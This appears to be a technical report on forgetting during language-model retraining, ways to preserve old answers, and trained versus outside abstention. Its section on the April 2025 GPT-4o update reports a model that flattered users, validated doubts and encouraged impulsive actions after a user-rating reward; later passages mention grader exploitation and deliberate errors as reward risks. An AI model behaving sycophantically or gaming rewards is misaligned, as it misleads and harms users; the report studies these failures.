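| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning training without prior instruction tuning | R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
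| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much varied data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7% | 6.7% |

The models also sampled their words at random, which adds more chance changes. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of how many, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed the model it started from. It lost 1.3% and repaired 1.4%. Most of the losses in the table are well above that level, although smaller models may vary more from run to run.

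Narrow training did the most damage. Training in code or mathematics broke more answers on these general benchmarks than it fixed, while instruction tuning and broader reasoning training fixed more than they broke. Training usually broke fewer answers in larger models. The s1.1 training broke 7.7% of answers at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion.

The losses also varied by ability. Instruction tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 4.2% of the answers in mathematics and repaired 19.0%. In the "culture" category, it lost 16.5% and repaired 5.2%. The category has only two tests, one about sports and one about movie recommendations, so this result is weak evidence of a general loss of cultural knowledge.

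Some losses were formatting failures. The Nemotron model often put its answer inside Python code, where the grading program could miss it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, reports that the models retained almost everything they appeared to forget. An apparent loss of common sense, for example, came from the format of the answers. A formatting failure still matters if other software has to read the output, but fixing it doesn't require teaching the model the facts again.

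### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also damage behavior that accuracy tests don't measure. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models' responses less complete, reducing a measure of coverage by 0.9% for Qwen models, 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma.

A well-documented commercial example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

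OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn higher rewards more likely, and users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles forgetting in one respect, because training improved what the combined reward measured while too little in that reward protected the earlier behavior.

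Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish a count of lost answers, so the case can't be compared with the rates above. But it shows that a developer can miss a serious loss when none of its release tests measure the behavior that changed.

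## How well can retraining preserve old skills?

Some training methods preserve old skills far better than ordinary fine-tuning. In the best results, a model learns its new task while its average score on unrelated benchmarks falls by less than three points, or not at all. Most of these methods either have the model learn from its own answers or make it rehearse its old behavior alongside the new task.

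### Learning from the model's own answers

The usual way to fine-tune a language model is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, the model itself writes several answers to each training question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The model writes new answers throughout training, so it always learns from its current behavior.

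In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. With reinforcement learning, the language model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it got better at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with large losses on the benchmarks.

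In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average change in its scores on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers generated by the larger Llama 3.3 70B. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

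| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
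| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it usually makes wrong answers less probable. To find out whether this reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of reinforcement learning that learns only from the model's own right answers, and an offline method that learns from right and wrong answers from other sources. The first forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning, and the second forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to protect old skills, even when the model doesn't learn from wrong answers.

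A developer can get much of this benefit without full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the training questions, then fine-tuned the models on the correct answers. These models were at least as accurate as those trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. Writing the answers only once, before training began, did not work nearly as well.

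The main limitation of reinforcement learning is that a model can learn from its own right answers only if it sometimes produces them. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on Brazil's official clinical guidelines, which the model knew little about. Reinforcement learning on true-or-false statements raised its accuracy on new statements from 59.4% to 64.2%, but on open questions only from 27.9% to 29.4%. Training on rewritten versions of the guidelines raised the open-question score to 86.3%. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to improving skills a model partly has than to teaching it missing facts.

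### Does KL divergence govern forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy learning in terms of *KL divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over possible answers,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and large if $p$'s typical answers are very improbable under $q$.

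Suppose a model correctly solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. Keeping only its right answers gives 75% A and 25% B, a distribution with a divergence of 0.22 from the original. A model that perfectly learns a training set using only method B has a divergence of 1.61. Both new models are always right, but the second has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the right answers gives the always-right distribution closest to the original. Under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that on-policy reinforcement learning converges to the closest such distribution that the model can represent.

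They then claim that the divergence $D(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})$, measured only on questions from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. To test this, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For language models, the divergence explained 71%.

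The best evidence that divergence causes forgetting is that the small network forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning when the researchers trained it on the correct labels with the lowest possible divergence. They could calculate those labels only because the task was so simple.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across 18 training runs with two small language models, so a straight line would explain only 27% of the variation. Part of the weakness comes from combining three tasks whose divergences differ greatly in size. When calculated for each task from their published figures, the correlations are 0.75 for instruction following, 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.90 for arithmetic.

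Even those higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning, which had more of both. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on a larger model's answers and one on the original model's own answers. In four of the six comparisons between these two kinds, the model that diverged more forgot less.

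The second kind, a fixed set of the original model's right answers, also shows a gap between the theory and actual training. These answers are a sample from the distribution that the proof identifies as closest. Yet after training on such answers to general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 1B had a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning, and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Repeated training on a fixed sample probably pushed the model well past the distribution that the sample came from. KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't fully determine what a model forgets.

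### Replaying old behavior

*Replay* mixes material that represents the model's earlier abilities into the new training. This supplies the term for old answers that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out of its loss. Marek and colleagues use

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}},\qquad L_{\text{replay}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

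where $x$ is a stretch of replayed text, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' probabilities for the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero as long as the new version makes the same predictions on the replayed text as the old one.

Developers who fine-tune an open model rarely have its original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker for the start of a text, and it produced passages resembling scientific abstracts, essays and computer code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and checked for forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

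Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its scores on those tests. The KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. When the researchers trained the model to predict the OLMo text in the usual way, without the penalty, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

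This may help explain why adding general web text helped so little in the Brazilian study. Abonizio and colleagues mixed the guideline texts with an equal amount of web text and trained on both in the usual way. With their largest training set, the average on other tests was 64.3%, against 64.1% without the web text, and accuracy on open guideline questions was 80.0% instead of 86.3%. Another possible reason is that the web text was mostly English, while the model was learning Portuguese material.

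Replay can also speed up training. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more steps. In tests on very small models, Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

The choice of replayed text matters a great deal for models used as assistants. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small models new facts from biomedical or engineering texts, using 9,600 questions with short answers. The accuracy of one model, SmolLM3-3B, rose by 21 percentage points on the biomedical questions but fell from 71% to 9% on following instructions.

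Retraining mostly damaged how the models responded. Across the three models and two subjects, scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that required a written response, but by 0.4 points on MMLU, which the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Typical responses to the instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in all lowercase, SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

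Shi and colleagues then applied the same KL penalty to different texts. The table gives averages in percentage points, with the loss averaged over all five tests.

| Text on which the penalty applied | Gain on new questions | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new training answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text the model generated without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

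The last method has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then keeps the new version close to those answers during training. This directly protects the model's behavior in the situations where people use an assistant. The answers need to be the model's own. In a variant without the KL penalty, the model still lost 7.5 points when training replayed the instruction collection's ready-made answers, compared with 3.1 points when it replayed the model's own.

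Limiting divergence on the new task prevented only about a quarter of the loss of old skills, while limiting it on general instructions prevented more than nine-tenths. This is further evidence that divergence on the new task doesn't fully explain the loss.

Unprompted text protected old skills less here than in the Verilog experiment. One likely reason is that the Verilog experiment measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, while most of the damage Shi and colleagues found was in written responses.

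### Self-distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In *self-distillation*, both start as the same model. Shenfeld and others proposed a version called SDFT in 2026, in which the teacher sees the question and the right answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Training is therefore on-policy, but it doesn't need a program to score the answers.

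Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared SDFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with their own variant. In the variant, the student doesn't write anything. It learns to match the teacher's probabilities along the right answer from the training set. These are their results for Qwen2.5-3B, with accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on five general benchmarks:

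| Training | Tool use: new task | Tool use: general | Recent news: new task | Recent news: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 64.4% | 1.5% | 64.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.8% | 59.7% | 36.8% | 57.4% |
| SDFT | 55.7% | 61.7% | 10.3% | 59.7% |
| Their variant | 66.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 57.9% |

On tool use, where the model already had some skill, SDFT kept about two points more of the model's general ability but scored five points lower on the new task. On recent news, which the model had never seen, SDFT preserved old skills mainly because it learned so little. The student's own answers were usually wrong, and a student learns new facts poorly from a teacher's corrections to wrong answers. The variant learned the news as well as supervised fine-tuning did, but it forgot almost as much.

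Shi and colleagues also tested SDFT on new facts. It gained 8.5 points and lost 14.2, so it learned less and forgot much more than replay of the model's own answers.

### The dispute over LoRA

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns becomes $W+BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

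One might expect such a restricted change to do less damage, and Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 found that LoRA learned less but forgot more. In one, a small test, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text. In the other, the Brazilian study, either one or four language models rewrote the guidelines to produce the training text. The table compares the Brazilian study's results with those of Shi and colleagues, in percentage points.

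| Study | Full fine-tuning: gain | LoRA: gain | Full fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | LoRA: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abonizio and colleagues, one rewriting model | 38.4 | 37.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Abonizio and colleagues, four rewriting models | 58.4 | 49.2 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | 15.2 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 13.7 |

The amount learned explains part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained for only 300 steps, and LoRA forgot half as much as full fine-tuning but learned only a third as much. LoRA therefore lost 2.7 points for each point it gained, compared with 1.8 for full fine-tuning. Abonizio and colleagues made three passes through 18 to 70 million tokens, enough for LoRA to learn nearly as much as full fine-tuning in one case, and its losses were larger. In all three rows, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning for each point gained.

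These ratios are only a rough guide, because forgetting may not grow in proportion to learning. A fair test would run each method at many settings and compare how much old skill is lost for the same gain on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

The studies also differ in their learning rates. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues used one ten times as high. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate for both, which could explain why LoRA learned less in their test. It doesn't obviously explain why LoRA forgot more, since low rates usually reduce forgetting. Abonizio and colleagues give no learning rate or value of $r$ for LoRA in their comparison, so poor settings could explain some of their result.

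Abonizio and colleagues suggest a different cause, based on earlier work by Shuttleworth and colleagues. LoRA can add strong new directions to a weight matrix that are almost unrelated to the existing ones, and these "intruder dimensions" may interfere with other tasks. The Brazilian results fit this account, but the study didn't examine the weights to check it. Until this is settled, developers can't count on LoRA to protect old answers.

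### Training aimed at lost answers

Some researchers specifically train updated models to keep the correct answers that an update might otherwise lose. Echterhoff and colleagues developed a method for updates that replace the underlying model. They first train each task's new adapter normally, then train it further as a *compatibility adapter*, which learns from both the old and the new system.

At each token of a training example, the method checks whether the adapter's most probable prediction is right. If so, training keeps the adapter close to the normally updated system. If not, training moves it towards the old system:

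$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,D(p_i^{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_i)+(1-m_i)\,D(p_i^{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_i)\Big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the adapter's prediction for token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Once the system is in use, only the finished adapter has to run. The table shows lost answers as a share of all test questions. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

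| Update and test | Lost, normal update | Lost, compatibility adapter | Accuracy, normal update | Accuracy, compatibility adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 11.6% | 7.6% | 74.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 8.5% | 7.6% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, PIQA | 6.2% | 6.1% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
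| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |

The adapter helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. Part of the benefit came from making fewer errors overall. For Llama on HellaSwag, the total error rate fell by about a quarter. If lost answers had fallen in proportion, they would have dropped from 10.3% to 7.8%. They dropped to 6.1%, so the adapter also gave some additional protection. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both models.

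*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to preference training, which teaches a model to give responses that people prefer. It penalizes the new model for departing from the old one only where the new one appears to have become worse, for example because a separate scoring model scores its response lower. The new model can still improve elsewhere without penalty.

The FlipGuard paper tested its method with two training algorithms on four datasets and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the old and new responses. After normal training, GPT-4 Turbo judged 20% to 54% of the new responses worse than the old ones. With FlipGuard the range was 16% to 32%, and the share fell in all eight combinations of algorithm and dataset. Not all of these responses are lost correct answers, because a response can be worse without being wrong. Some verdicts will also be noise, since a judge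 choosing between two equally good responses will sometimes prefer the old one.

### What the best methods still lose

The main results for reinforcement learning, replay and self-distillation are benchmark averages. In an average, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, as they did in Cho and colleagues' medical fine-tune. Shi and colleagues' best method lowers average scores by 2.4 points, so at least 2.4% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong. The average changes for reinforcement learning are near zero, but they don't show how many answers became wrong.

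Shi and colleagues also checked how often fine-tuned models failed on individual questions that their original models had answered correctly. The failure rate was lowest, at just under 20%, when the new response's length was within 25% of the original's, and much higher when the new response was far shorter or longer. This figure combines 60 models trained by different methods, so the rate for the best method alone could be considerably lower.

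Echterhoff and colleagues measured lost answers directly and found that, even with the compatibility adapter, the update to Llama 2 lost 8% of previously correct answers on HellaSwag and 31% on GSM8K. Preserving answers is harder when replacing the underlying model than when fine-tuning it, so these rates don't show how many answers reinforcement learning or replay would lose. The models trained in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

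## Should abstention be trained in or added outside?

In the most direct comparison so far, only one of three abstention-training methods had a lower average risk than an outside rule added to the original model, mainly because its answers were better. Developers can get that benefit by training for accuracy alone and using an outside rule for abstention, which also lets them change how often the system answers without retraining it.

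### How a model learns to abstain

The supervised approach uses labels that show the model which questions it can't answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They appended "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then fine-tuned the model on these labeled answers. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and says whether it is sure, and the operator can treat "unsure" as an abstention.

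This version still trains the model on correct answers it couldn't already give, which Kaplan and colleagues found can make it forget other facts. Another version replaces those answers with "I don't know". In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), a model trained this way was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. With longer training, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the other's stayed at 61.8%. But the model trained with "I don't know" labels answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, so it correctly answered just 34% to 36% of the full set.

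Supervised labels describe what the model knew before training and can become outdated as it learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current responses. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) uses the rewards of +1, 0 and −1 described earlier. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

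Suppose a group contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers:

| Response | TruthRL reward | Advantage | Accuracy-only reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.51 | +1 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

With TruthRL's reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group of sampled responses has more wrong answers than right ones. With the accuracy-only reward, an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer, so the model learns to guess.

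Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with both rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to consult:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with accuracy training, TruthRL reduced the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. Adding an outside abstention rule to the accuracy-trained model might have a similar effect, so these results don't show that abstention has to be trained in.

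Other methods use preference training that favors admitting ignorance over answering wrongly, according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026). *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds a special rejection token. The model learns to give this token a high probability when it lacks the knowledge to continue, and that probability penalizes uncertain continuations during generation.

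### Separating better answers from better abstentions

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of a drop in risk comes from better answers and how much from better-chosen abstentions. They divide the earlier formula for remaining errors (initial errors, minus net corrections, minus wrong answers withheld) by the number of answers given. If the system answers a share $c$ of the questions, its risk is

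$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate with no abstention. *Answering ability*, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *Distinguishing ability*, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

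In the 1,000-question example, the original model made 200 errors, and the detector withheld 150 answers, 120 of them wrong. Suppose an abstention-trained version also declines 150 questions, 120 of which the original got wrong. Both systems have a distinguishing ability of 80%. But among the 850 questions it answers, the trained model corrects 50 of the original's errors and gets 16 questions wrong that the original got right, so its answering ability is 34/850, or 4%.

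| | $r_0/c$ | Minus answering term | Minus distinguishing term | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 23.5% | 0% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Abstention-trained model | 23.5% | 4.0% | 14.1% | 5.4% |

The trained model has a much lower risk even though it is no better at choosing when to abstain.

The formula is exact, but it scores every abstention by whether the original model's answer was correct. If the original model was wrong and training has since taught it the right answer, the formula still counts declining the question as a good abstention.

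### The comparison at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. They trained each model separately on three sets of factual questions, Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, for nine combinations in all. The models answered without looking anything up. One language model graded answers during training and a different one graded the tests, so that a model couldn't score well just by exploiting the training grader. The test grader agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 300 responses.

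They first compared TruthRL, at matched coverage, with outside rules that withheld the original model's least confident answers. The table shows distinguishing ability averaged over the nine combinations. The figure for random withholding is calculated from the published risks.

| Method | Share of declined questions that the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Random withholding | about 55% |
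| Mean log-probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL looks much better than an outside rule that uses log-probability, which is barely better than chance here. But TruthRL is no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to decline. They averaged 84.29% and 84.64% respectively, and were never more than 1.4 points apart in any of the nine combinations. TruthRL still had the lower average risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because it answered better. Its answering ability was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.07%.

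Small differences in distinguishing ability can matter when a system answers few questions. At 20% coverage, the factor $(1-c)/c$ is 4, so each point of distinguishing ability changes the risk by four points. On PopQA with Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy was only one point better than TruthRL at distinguishing errors, but this outweighed TruthRL's better answers. The risk was 28.5% with semantic entropy and 31.5% with TruthRL.

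### Training for accuracy, then selecting

These results suggest training the model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to an outside rule. Zhang and colleagues call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select", or TAPS. They trained each model by reinforcement learning with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then added an outside confidence score. When the score came from a probe, they fitted the probe to the model after this training.

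The table compares TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method that recalculates the value of abstaining during training. Each row gives average risk at the coverage of one abstention-trained method, and the numbers after TruthRL are the rewards for abstaining.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with semantic entropy | Original model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
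|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than an outside rule applied to a model with no extra training. Only TruthRL was competitive, and TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.49 points on average.

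That average comes almost entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on which TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, it won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are also not independent, because the three versions of TruthRL share the same nine combinations of model and question set. For the two instruction-tuned models, TAPS and TruthRL are best treated as tied. The study tested only short factual questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so TAPS's advantage on reasoning models needs testing on other tasks and larger models.

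### Control over coverage

When the two methods have similar risks, the outside rule has the advantage of an adjustable threshold. An abstention-trained model's coverage depends on its training reward. If abstaining earns $a$ and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays more on average when

$$p-(1-p) > a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

An ideal learner would therefore answer when its chance of being right was at least 25% if $a=-0.5$, or at least 75% if $a=+0.5$. But changing $a$ had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests. TruthRL's coverage varied by less than five points across these settings in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the model answered more often when abstaining earned more, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

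Wei and colleagues had better control on CRAG. Llama-3.1-8B declined 15.4% of questions with $a=-0.5$, 24.0% with $a=0$ and 33.7% with $a=+0.5$. Its risk, calculated from the published figures, fell from 32% to 26% and then 24%. Rewards can therefore control coverage in some settings, but each new level of coverage requires another training run.

GRPO's scaling may be one reason the reward sometimes has so little effect. Suppose four of five responses to a question are abstentions worth 0 and the fifth is wrong. The wrong response's advantage is −2 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model rarely attempts a question, this cancellation makes training behave as if the penalty were always 1. The model then learns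 to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developers intended.

Che and colleagues also describe a more serious failure, in which the model stops answering almost entirely. Training on questions the model usually gets wrong pushes it towards abstaining, and this can spread to questions it can answer, because the same weights affect both. Once the model rarely answers, training does little to reverse this, because the signal that changes its tendency to answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it answers. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.1%. Developers usually add a KL penalty for departing from the original model, which should push $p$ back up, but its effect shrinks by the same factor.

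The researchers demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mix on which answering everything would lose reward on average. They tested the model on 500 other questions it was good at. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1%, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median probability stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

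Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoids the collapse partly because answering may earn a positive reward on average in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation. In five of Zhang and colleagues' nine combinations, the original model got more than half of the test questions wrong, so answering everything would probably have earned a negative reward on average in training too. TruthRL still answered 20% to 51% of the questions.

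Che and colleagues also propose moving abstention outside the model. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence $c$, and the operator applies a threshold only in use. The reward for the report is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model scores best on average by reporting its actual chance of being right. On its own, this reward would encourage deliberate errors, because a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence averages 0.76, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets 1. The researchers therefore add a larger reward for being right. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the system answered 98% of questions at 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's hidden states with a probe, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to state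 it reliably in words.

Some models trained to abstain give operators more control than others. R-Tuning's original version always answers before saying whether it is sure, and Hanning Zhang and colleagues used the probability of "sure" in a graded confidence score. An operator could set a threshold on that score, but the matched-coverage study used only the yes-or-no statement. With TruthRL, an operator can add a probe to withhold more answers, though no outside rule can recover an answer the model never gave. On Qwen3-8B, adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage.

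### Accuracy training can remove abstention

Training for accuracy also has a drawback if the operator still relies on the model to decline some questions. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, but the usual reward gives no credit for recognizing that a problem has no answer.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer directly, such as those that had no known answer, contained a false premise or left out necessary context. They measured *abstention recall*, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. For Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, though not on those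 with missing context. The final stage, training with verifiable rewards, lowered it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models their developers started from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even in mathematics and science. The developers trained both models to imitate other models' written reasoning, so verifiable rewards can't be the direct cause of the drop. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall without causing many more needless abstentions. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

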